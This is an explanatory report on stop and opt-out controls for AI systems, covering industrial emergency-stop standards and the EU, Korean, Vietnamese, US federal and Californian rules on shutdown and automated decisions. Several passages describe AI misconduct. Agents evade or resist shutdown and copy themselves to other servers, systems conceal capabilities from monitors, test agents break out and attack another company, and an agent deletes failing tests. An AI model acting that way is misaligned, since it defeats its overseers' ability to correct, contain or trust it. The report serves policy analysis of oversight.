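# Shutdown and opt-out controls for autonomous AI systems: design, law and usability

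## What it means to stop an AI system or opt out of one

Shutdown and opt-out controls let people halt an AI system that is already running, or refuse to be subject to one. They include the stop button in an assistant's window, a government order that takes a model out of service, and a web link for declining automated decisions as a customer. Much of the vocabulary comes from older machines such as factory presses, chemical plants and trains.

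The hardest cases involve AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser, files or accounts. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by this access to tools, which lets agents take actions that a chatbot only describes. For example, an agent with the wrong file path deletes the wrong file, whereas a chatbot with the same wrong path misinforms its user.

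### Stopping, pausing, overriding and opting out

A stop control is any means by which a person or authority halts a running AI system. "Kill switch" is the popular name for an emergency stop control, and a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. A pause is a temporary halt from which the system can resume without a full restart. In an override, a person rejects or reverses one output or decision while the system keeps running.

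Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the milder controls with a car that parks itself. The driver sees preschoolers approaching and pauses the car until they have passed. If she notices that the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she may take the wheel and finish parking herself while the automation waits. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, covers such transfers of control, including the resources they require.

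Overrides are better suited to office and plant decisions. A warehouse system proposes to reorder some goods, and a manager changes the quantity before the order goes out. A maintenance system recommends a new pump, and the plant operator, who has a spare ready, keeps the old one running to see whether the prediction was right. Herrmann distinguishes these milder controls from the emergency stop, which ends a process completely. He favors them because people with many automated processes around them cannot follow each one closely and need a way to deal with the occasional exception. If they have to step in repeatedly, he argues, the system needs replacing or reconfiguring. He adds that people must be able to tell when the automation has taken over again, or they may wrongly assume that it has.

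An opt-out is a person's refusal to have an automated system used on them or their data, or to have an AI feature active in a product. A job applicant who asks for a human to read her application is opting out, and so is an office worker who turns off the assistant in his email program. In both cases the system keeps running for everyone else, so opting out does little to stop it from causing widespread harm. Shutting the system down does more than is needed when someone objects only to how it treats her.

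Different parties hold these controls. In EU law, a provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, and a deployer uses it in its own work. A provider can withdraw a model or cut off access to it. A deployer, such as a bank that sorts loan applications with the model, can remove it from its own process. A user can usually halt their own session. An affected person is someone a system acts on or decides about, who often has no account with it and no access to its controls. Perez imagines an agent that runs a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. The child sees the danger but cannot use the system to stop it. A public authority may have the legal power to order a halt but no technical means of carrying it out.

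### The industrial emergency stop

Kill switches are common on factory floors, as The Indian Express (2026) noted in an explainer on proposed AI equivalents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out design principles for emergency stops on machines in standard 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). An emergency stop is meant to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress, and a person must be able to trigger it with a single action. It must always be available and override every other operation, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine stays still until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The familiar emergency stop has a red actuator on a yellow background, according to the trade magazine Control Design.

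Some less familiar clauses are more directly relevant to AI. ISO requires emergency stops to be designed so that the person at the button does not have to consider the consequences before pressing it. This is demanding because the engineers must work out those consequences beforehand. Each button also has a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that it stops. ISO treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safeguards, not a substitute for them, and does not require one on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

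How a machine comes to rest is a separate matter. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. The motor then coasts down or a mechanical brake catches it, as the drive maker Lenze's *Stop categories* explains. A bench grinder whose wheel spins on after the power has gone is an everyday example.
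- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In the robot maker Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, this is the orderly stop: the arm slows down, stands still and only then loses power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and keeps the power on. A robot arm that halts with a part in its grip and holds it there, ready to continue, is in this condition.

Lenze rules out category 2 stops for emergencies and reserves them for changes of operating mode. The IEC standard makes a narrow exception where cutting the power would create a further risk. The power may then stay on after an emergency stop, provided that something monitors the standstill and can safely cut the power if the standstill fails.

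The categories apply only loosely to software. Killing an agent's process in the middle of a task resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish or undo its current step and then withdrawing its access resembles category 1. A paused agent is more like the arm that has stopped moving but is still under power, because the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let it use an account or service) may still work.

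### Why a halt can do harm

A chemical plant is the clearest example of why operators shouldn't stop a system by simply cutting all power. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operator wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan a shutdown sequence that ends in a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm, including harm caused by the halt itself. They design many plants so that even a loss of power or signal moves the process towards that state.

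A system can also stop without staying safe. Perez describes how, on the night of 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off the fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, following railway instructions. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the pressure leaked away. Shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll, and the derailment and explosions in the town killed 47 people. Nobody had made sure that the train would stay in place after the firefighters shut the locomotive down.

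A halted software agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. According to Perez, a clean stop has to close each of these. If a user halts an agent after it has cancelled her old insurance policy but before it has bought the new one, she is left uninsured. At a larger scale, The Indian Express warns that power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that an abrupt shutdown of AI systems could disrupt daily life. The EU's rule on a "stop" button for high-risk AI reflects the same concern by requiring the halt to end in a safe state, though even a safe halt does not reverse what the system did beforehand.

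### Four questions and four settings

Perez objects to the word "switch" because it makes an institutional problem sound like a hardware problem. In his view, any arrangement for stopping something has to answer four questions, which he later uses to examine some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. The first, which he calls technical affordances, is what people can technically halt, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects. The second, interruption authority, is who may halt it and against whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence is enough to justify a halt. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts in the decision, any bystander's or only an expert's. The answers differ across four settings.

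| Setting | What can people halt? | Who may halt it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and in general safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain sight | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in stages; an abrupt halt is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds that standards and licences fix in advance | Certified experts and officials |
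| Railway | A train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers assess it and can act themselves | Triggers that rulebooks lay down for each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
| AI agents | Parts of the system, while other parts may run on | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the firm's own judgement, on evidence that the system may corrupt | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

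Even an escalator's emergency stop requires a decision about how prominently to advertise it, because stopping abruptly can injure riders. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its stop buttons, for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider died, strangled by clothing that had caught in an escalator.

In a process plant, the person who notices a danger may lack the authority to act. California's refinery rule therefore lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

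A train that stops on the line becomes an obstacle for the train behind. In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the guard of a stopped train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail as a warning. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

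Perez treats the plant and the railway as difficult to stop in different ways, not as successive levels of difficulty. Stopping an AI agent can combine these difficulties, because the halt may have to follow a safe sequence, come from someone with proven authority and reach several organisations at once. He adds that a capable agent, unlike a train or reactor, may model the stop mechanism and act to get round it.

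### Why an agent has no single plug

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output. When a user asks it to send an email, it issues a request, and a separate program with access to the email account carries out the request. The agent also relies on connectors to other services, those services themselves and the cloud machines that run the software, and these parts often have different owners.

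Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its invoices and the agent starts paying the wrong people. The owner can close the window, but the program may still be running on a rented server. Even if the cloud company shuts that server down, a payment the agent has already scheduled with the bank will still go out. The bank can stop the payments by canceling the agent's credential, but the agent can still write to customers. The model's developer can cut off the firm's access but may not know that anything is wrong.

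The Indian Express reports that the largest AI systems run across many data centres, with backup systems designed to save workloads in an outage. This resilience also makes it harder to shut them down on purpose. Some experts would build an off switch into the chips, but the redesign could take years. Any powerful central switch would also be an attractive target for hackers.

An agent can still be stopped. Perez stresses that the program around the model is conventional software, and that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will work on it whatever the model produces. But different parties control these measures, and using one may leave the rest of the agent's activity running.

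### Formal compliance and effective control

Formal compliance means having the control and the documents that a rule requires. Effective control means that the people concerned can notice a problem, reach the control in time and get the result they intended.

A stop control can be present and still go unused, as happened on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, although by Perez's account it had the marking and signs that the law requires. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator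 trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot establish that the campaign made the difference, but they show that the usefulness of a control can vary greatly on the same machine.

With AI systems, the gap between having a control and using it effectively is often harder to see. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. An overseer with this bias doesn't use the stop control because she sees no problem. Approval fatigue occurs when people have to approve so many actions that they pay less attention, as when a user clicks "allow" on the fortieth request without reading it. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people away from choices they would otherwise make, such as opting out. A company can put its opt-out link in pale grey at the foot of a page, several screens away from the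 bright button that accepts everything, and still satisfy a rule that requires only a link.

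## What laws require of stop controls

How effective a stop control is depends partly on what the law requires, and most lawmakers have required very little. The European Union's AI Act has the longest set of provisions. It divides responsibility for stopping AI systems among human overseers, companies, national authorities and the European Commission.

### The EU's "stop" button

The AI Act's stop clause applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets human overseers intervene in their operation or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

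Several phrases soften this duty. It applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The clause also joins intervening and interrupting with "or", so a provider could argue that a way to intervene is enough, though courts may reject that argument.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides the stop button for the people assigned to oversee the system. It gives no access to a job applicant whom the system is rejecting, and Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button either. The Act sets no threshold of evidence for using it. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) leaves the overseer to decide when to stop a system that is not performing as intended.

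An overseer at a bank may press the stop button if she notices that the credit system has refused every applicant from one town since the morning. But the Act does not define a safe state, so the provider's design determines whether half-processed applications wait, go to a human or count as refused. The Act also has no rule on who may approve a restart, or on what grounds.

The provider must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. Both duties apply before deployment, so a provider can formally comply before anyone has used the stop button under working conditions. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers who cannot do this may never see a reason to press the button.

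The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the stop clause, which has its original wording in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. As passed in 2024, the Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus set later outer limits of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a provider might not have to supply a stop button until December 2027.

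### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

The Act's other stopping provisions apply to a deployer's use of a system or to its presence on the market.

| Provision | Who acts | On what grounds | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The assigned overseer | The overseer's own judgement | The running system |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that the system presents a risk | The deployer's own use |
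| Article 79 | A national authority, through the company first | A finding that a risky system breaks the rules | Sale and, through a recall, use |
| Article 82 | A national authority, through the company | A finding that a system presents a risk although it follows the rules | Whatever is needed to remove the risk |
| Article 83 | A national authority | A lasting formal fault, such as a missing CE safety mark | Sale and, through a recall, use |
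| Article 93(1)(c) | The Commission, through the provider | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Availability of a general-purpose model |

Under Article 26(5), the deployer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspend, which Perez calls a self-judging trigger. A recruitment agency that depends on its screening software has an incentive to treat a few strange rejections as coincidence. Even if it suspends the software, other agencies can keep using the same product. The agency must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority, which can act more widely.

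The authority's powers come from product-safety law and can take weeks to have an effect. When an authority finds under Article 79 that a system breaks the rules, it gives the company at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority must act itself. A three-week wait may be tolerable for a faulty appliance, but an AI agent can cause harm within hours. The authority's power to stop a running system is also indirect, because it depends on the Act's definition of a recall, which includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use.

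Article 82 covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous. It gives people in other countries less protection than they have against non-compliant systems. When one country justifiably restricts a non-compliant system, every member state must restrict it too. For a compliant system, the Commission decides only whether that country's measure was justified, and may propose others, so people in a neighbouring country could remain exposed to the system.

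Article 93 is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their systems. It allows the Commission to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the demand risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models also promise to withdraw a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

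These provisions fit together poorly. The Act sets out who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. Companies must report serious incidents within fifteen days, or within ten after a death and two in some of the gravest cases. Responsibility can also move away from the company that has the technical means to stop a system. If a small firm puts its own brand on a high-risk system, it generally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, though the original company may still run the model. The original company must then give the new provider cooperation and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires these for market approval paperwork, not for emergencies.

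### Seven of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main task is to govern AI systems or services, mostly from the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam. He included technical standards and company frameworks alongside laws. He excluded vehicle codes and other rules for older activities that now involve AI, as well as bans on particular outputs such as deepfakes. An instrument counted as having a binding stop requirement if it did at least one of the following:

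- gave a public authority power to order a halt
- obliged a company to carry one out
- required the system to be capable of halting

Seven qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The low proportion, seven out of 40, depends on how one counts the entries. Thirteen of them are US state laws on companion chatbots, which address the same problem in similar ways and contain no binding stop requirement in Perez's sense. If they count as one entry, the figure is seven out of 28. Twelve of those 28 are international texts, technical standards and company frameworks, most of which are not binding. Of the remaining 16, which are national or regional, nearly half have a stop requirement.

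Only three of the seven provide for halting a system that is already running: Vietnam's law, the EU AI Act and the older of the two Korean acts, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four provide for restricting a service or a customer's use of it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider must revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the licensed system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content. The system keeps running for everyone else. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service when its provider refuses to correct illegal content or the circumstances are serious. Its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other instrument in force that specifies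 what a company must preserve after a stop.

None of the instruments provides for halting an agent in several places at once, and none in force covers the servers that run an agent's program, their chips or their power supply. This makes the EU's "safe state" harder to interpret for agents, because whether an agent is safe after a halt depends on which part stopped and what the other parts kept doing.

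### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has had an explicit emergency shutdown clause, Article 60, since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but not to prevent a purely financial loss. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

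The weakness is that the science minister may only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could make a valid request to a company that has none. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organisation to support it, would work in an emergency. Several agencies could make the request, and each might assume that another would.

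Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The act mentions the older emergency shutdown just once, in a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, states more clearly who must stop an AI system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. When necessary, the authority can also require suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete assignment of stopping duties in any national instrument he examined.

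Vietnam's general rule applies only after a serious incident, whereas Korea's allows action against an imminent danger. Vietnam makes an exception for systems that were already running when the law took effect. These have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, and during that period the authority may suspend them if it finds a risk of serious harm. A law that combined Korea's earlier trigger with Vietnam's clearer duties would be stronger than either, but it would still need a rule on when operation may resume.

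### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

No US law in force specifically empowers an official to halt a running AI system. A federal executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to their most capable models but expressly creates no approval requirement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, contains no provision for stopping a system.

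California came close to requiring a stop control in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to maintain the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. Developers would have had to set out the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill extended the shutdown requirement to operators of large computing clusters, but gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

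Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed with its author that the state should not wait, but stressed that it was difficult to make rules before the evidence was in, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). In 2025 he signed a compromise, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the compromise as replacing regulatory control with transparency.

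The AI Kill Switch Act would go further than SB 1047 by letting the federal government order a halt. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 and announced it in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers only companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar channel. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

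Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

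- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

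An imminent threat would not be enough by itself, although sabotage or concealment might come before any physical harm. The list also excludes events during "structured testing", which could lead to disputes. The draft is dated 13 July, and eight days later OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal tests had broken out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Congressman Ted Lieu has since cited the attack as a reason to pass the bill (*AI kill switch bill*, 2026). OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during structured testing, while the government would presumably answer that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet. A clearer definition of "structured testing" would avoid this dispute.

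The bill has stronger requirements than the EU's Act for what happens after an order. The company must preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, inspection or similar check. A company that defies an order could face costs of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost as much as the system earned in a year. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming operation.

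By October 2026 the bill was before a House subcommittee and had one cosponsor, Moran. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A narrower Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act, did set a condition for resuming service. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the messages and decided what to do. The proposal did not become law.

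### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September, two years after his veto, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It asked state agencies whether the law should require a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that the switch worked. The agencies had until 16 November to advise on technical feasibility and likely effectiveness. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order did not itself require companies to install anything.

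The resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, include two proposals on shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

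UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Turkey's Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need strong evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control to issue the order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would then investigate. The proposal addresses more of Perez's questions than the federal bill does, and it covers resumption, which the EU's Act leaves open.

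The recommendations also call for several companies to take part in a shutdown. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would prepare with their cloud providers to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. An order to a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded, and the state's experts acknowledged that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

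California does not yet have any of these powers. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Arguments over a public shutdown power

A good argument for such a power is that governments will stop AI systems anyway, using whatever law is available. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the US has enormous power over the most capable AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Anthropic contested the order but, Perez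 reports, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

Supporters also doubt that developers will always be able or willing to stop their own systems. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argues that powerful systems may resist human intervention, and that the federal government needs clear authority and a process for shutting them down. A developer loses revenue every hour its model is offline, so it has a reason to wait for better evidence before stopping it. An official doesn't lose that revenue, which makes it easier to order a shutdown quickly but also makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely.

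Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. This criticism is only partly fair to the federal bill, which names an official, a set of measures and a list of incidents. But the bill's loss-of-control category is very broad. If a programmer asks an agent to fix software that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the bill could treat this everyday failure as a covered incident. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's response must be proportionate. California's focus on imminent catastrophe is narrower, but officials would have to predict the harm rather than point to something that had already happened.

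Shutting down a widely used model could also cause economic harm to customers who had done nothing wrong, perhaps including hospitals and banks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

The milder measures in the federal bill and California's least-restrictive rule are the main reply to the economic objection. They would let officials disable a dangerous capability, for instance, and leave the rest of a service running, but only if the company can separate the two. Moving customers to a backup needs a working backup, and the bill doesn't require hospitals or banks to keep one. The economic objection is therefore stronger against a complete shutdown than against a requirement that companies be able to carry out partial ones.

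Misuse is harder to rule out, because an administration could shut down a company it disliked, or threaten to do so to win concessions. Under the federal bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, which can generally suspend an agency's order while reviewing it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill also requires a report to Congress on each order, again with no deadline. If orders lapsed after a few days unless a court renewed them, misuse would be more difficult, and the first response to an emergency would not be delayed.

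## What laws require of opt-outs from automated decisions

A shutdown order does little for a job applicant rejected by a system that is lawful and working properly. Her protection comes mostly from privacy law, which in some places lets people refuse an automated decision about themselves and in others only lets them contest it afterwards. California has the most detailed rules of this kind, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's notice dated 2 December, still gives that deadline.

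### What California's rules cover

The rules form one article of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). They apply when a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" to make a "significant decision" about a California resident. The regulations define both terms more narrowly than their everyday meanings suggest.

The definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The technology need not be AI. Spreadsheets and calculators are exempt only if they do not replace a human decision, so a landlord's spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a certain income could count.

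A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Work includes hiring, pay, task allocation, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. Advertising does not count, and insurance and public benefits are not on the list. Government bodies and many non-profits are outside the rules. Mondaq's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, a guide for employers, gives the revenue threshold as $25 million a year for businesses run for profit and confirms that job applicants have the same rights as employees.

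### The notice, the link and the request

Before it uses the technology, the business must give a prominent notice, no later than when it collects the information it plans to feed in. The notice must state the specific purpose ("to make a significant decision" is too vague), the kinds of information that affect the output, how the business uses that output, and how it will make decisions about people who opt out. The notice may omit trade secrets.

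A business that deals with people online must include in this notice an opt-out link to an interactive form. The link's title only has to state what the person is opting out of. An earlier draft prescribed the title, but the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that requirement to give businesses more flexibility, according to its *Draft Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). The business must also offer a second method, such as a phone number, an email address or a paper form, and at least one method must match the way it usually deals with people. A cookie banner is not enough by itself, because cookies concern data collection, not necessarily the use of data in decisions.

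The California Privacy Protection Agency also regulates how businesses handle opt-out requests. Opting out must take few steps and be no harder than choosing the less private option. A design that unintentionally but substantially impairs people's choice is still a dark pattern if the business knows of the effect and leaves it in place. The business may not require an account or proof of identity, but it may ask for the information it needs to find the person's record. It can refuse a request if it has documented grounds to believe the request is fraudulent, but it must explain why. It must also give people a way to confirm their opt-out and wait a year before asking them to reconsider.

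If an opt-out request arrives before processing starts, the business must not start. If it arrives later, the business must stop as soon as feasible, within 15 business days at most, and tell its contractors to do the same. The opt-out rule does not require the business to reopen a decision it has already made. Screening software can reject an applicant seconds after she applies, so in hiring the right is useful mainly in the few minutes between reading the notice and sending the application.

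### The three exceptions

A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, and must analyse it together with other relevant information and consider whatever the person submits. The appeal must be easy to make. The business has ten business days to acknowledge it and 45 calendar days to answer, which it can extend to 90 if it explains the delay.

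Under the exception for hiring and admissions, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. An employer qualifies if it uses the technology solely to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. No such exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so an employer that automates those decisions must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

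Under earlier drafts of the hiring exception, employers qualified only if their use of the technology was necessary and they had evaluated it and put policies, procedures and training in place. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed the necessity test to make it "easier for them to qualify", and replaced the evaluation requirement with the condition that the technology works. Employers can therefore decide for themselves that they qualify, at least until a regulator asks for evidence. Some may still fall outside the exception because they must use the technology "solely" to assess how applicants would perform at work. The regulations do not count a person's interest in seeking other jobs as performance at work, so software that also scores applicants on how likely they are to leave probably does not qualify.

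The agency, however, deleted an exception for security and fraud prevention despite objections from businesses. It reasoned that the narrower definitions, the appeal route and the power to refuse fraudulent requests protect businesses well enough.

On 6 November 2026 the agency's board voted to begin formal rulemaking on amendments, according to Legal 500's *Proposed CCPA Regulations Advanced By CalPrivacy* (2026). Businesses would need a reasonable method of verifying the identity of anyone who appeals, and many more businesses would have to report how many privacy requests they receive. The amendments could take effect by mid-2027 and would not change the January deadline.

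### When a human decides

The exceptions matter only to businesses that the rules cover in the first place. A decision with enough "human involvement" is outside them, and the California Privacy Protection Agency sets three conditions for it. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
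- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A recruiter who approves a list of rejections without opening the files fails the second condition, whatever her job title.

This threshold was the main concession to business. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) had also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a loan officer mainly relies on. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency lacked the authority to go that far and that opt-outs should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. The final definition largely follows that position. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, attributes the narrower definition to industry opposition and a letter from the governor.

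Critics of the change told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies could escape the rules by adding a token reviewer, as they said businesses had already done under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They also raised automation bias and asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the agency answers that a reviewer who has to analyse the output must already devote the necessary time to it, and that a business cannot certify itself exempt from the rules. The first reply is a sensible reading of the text, but the second is harder to accept in practice, because a business that believes its reviewers qualify sends no notice, and the people it rejects have no particular reason to complain.

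### One applicant, three employers

Suppose that an accounts clerk in Fresno applies to three large companies in February 2027, and that each of them rejects her.

The first employer, a retailer, uses software to score applications and send rejections without anyone reading them. The retailer can probably claim the hiring exception, in which case it must give the applicant a notice that names the exception, but not an opt-out or an appeal. If it claims no exception, its notice must include an opt-out link. If she had used that link before applying, the retailer could not have run her application through the software. Using it now would stop the retailer from running the software on her data in future, but would not get her rejection reviewed.

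A business that uses automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision about someone must explain on request why it used the technology, how the technology arrived at its output about that person, and what part the output played in the decision. If a job applicant learns that a retailer's software misread the dates of her last job, she can ask the retailer to correct the data, but the rules on automated decisions do not require it to reconsider her.

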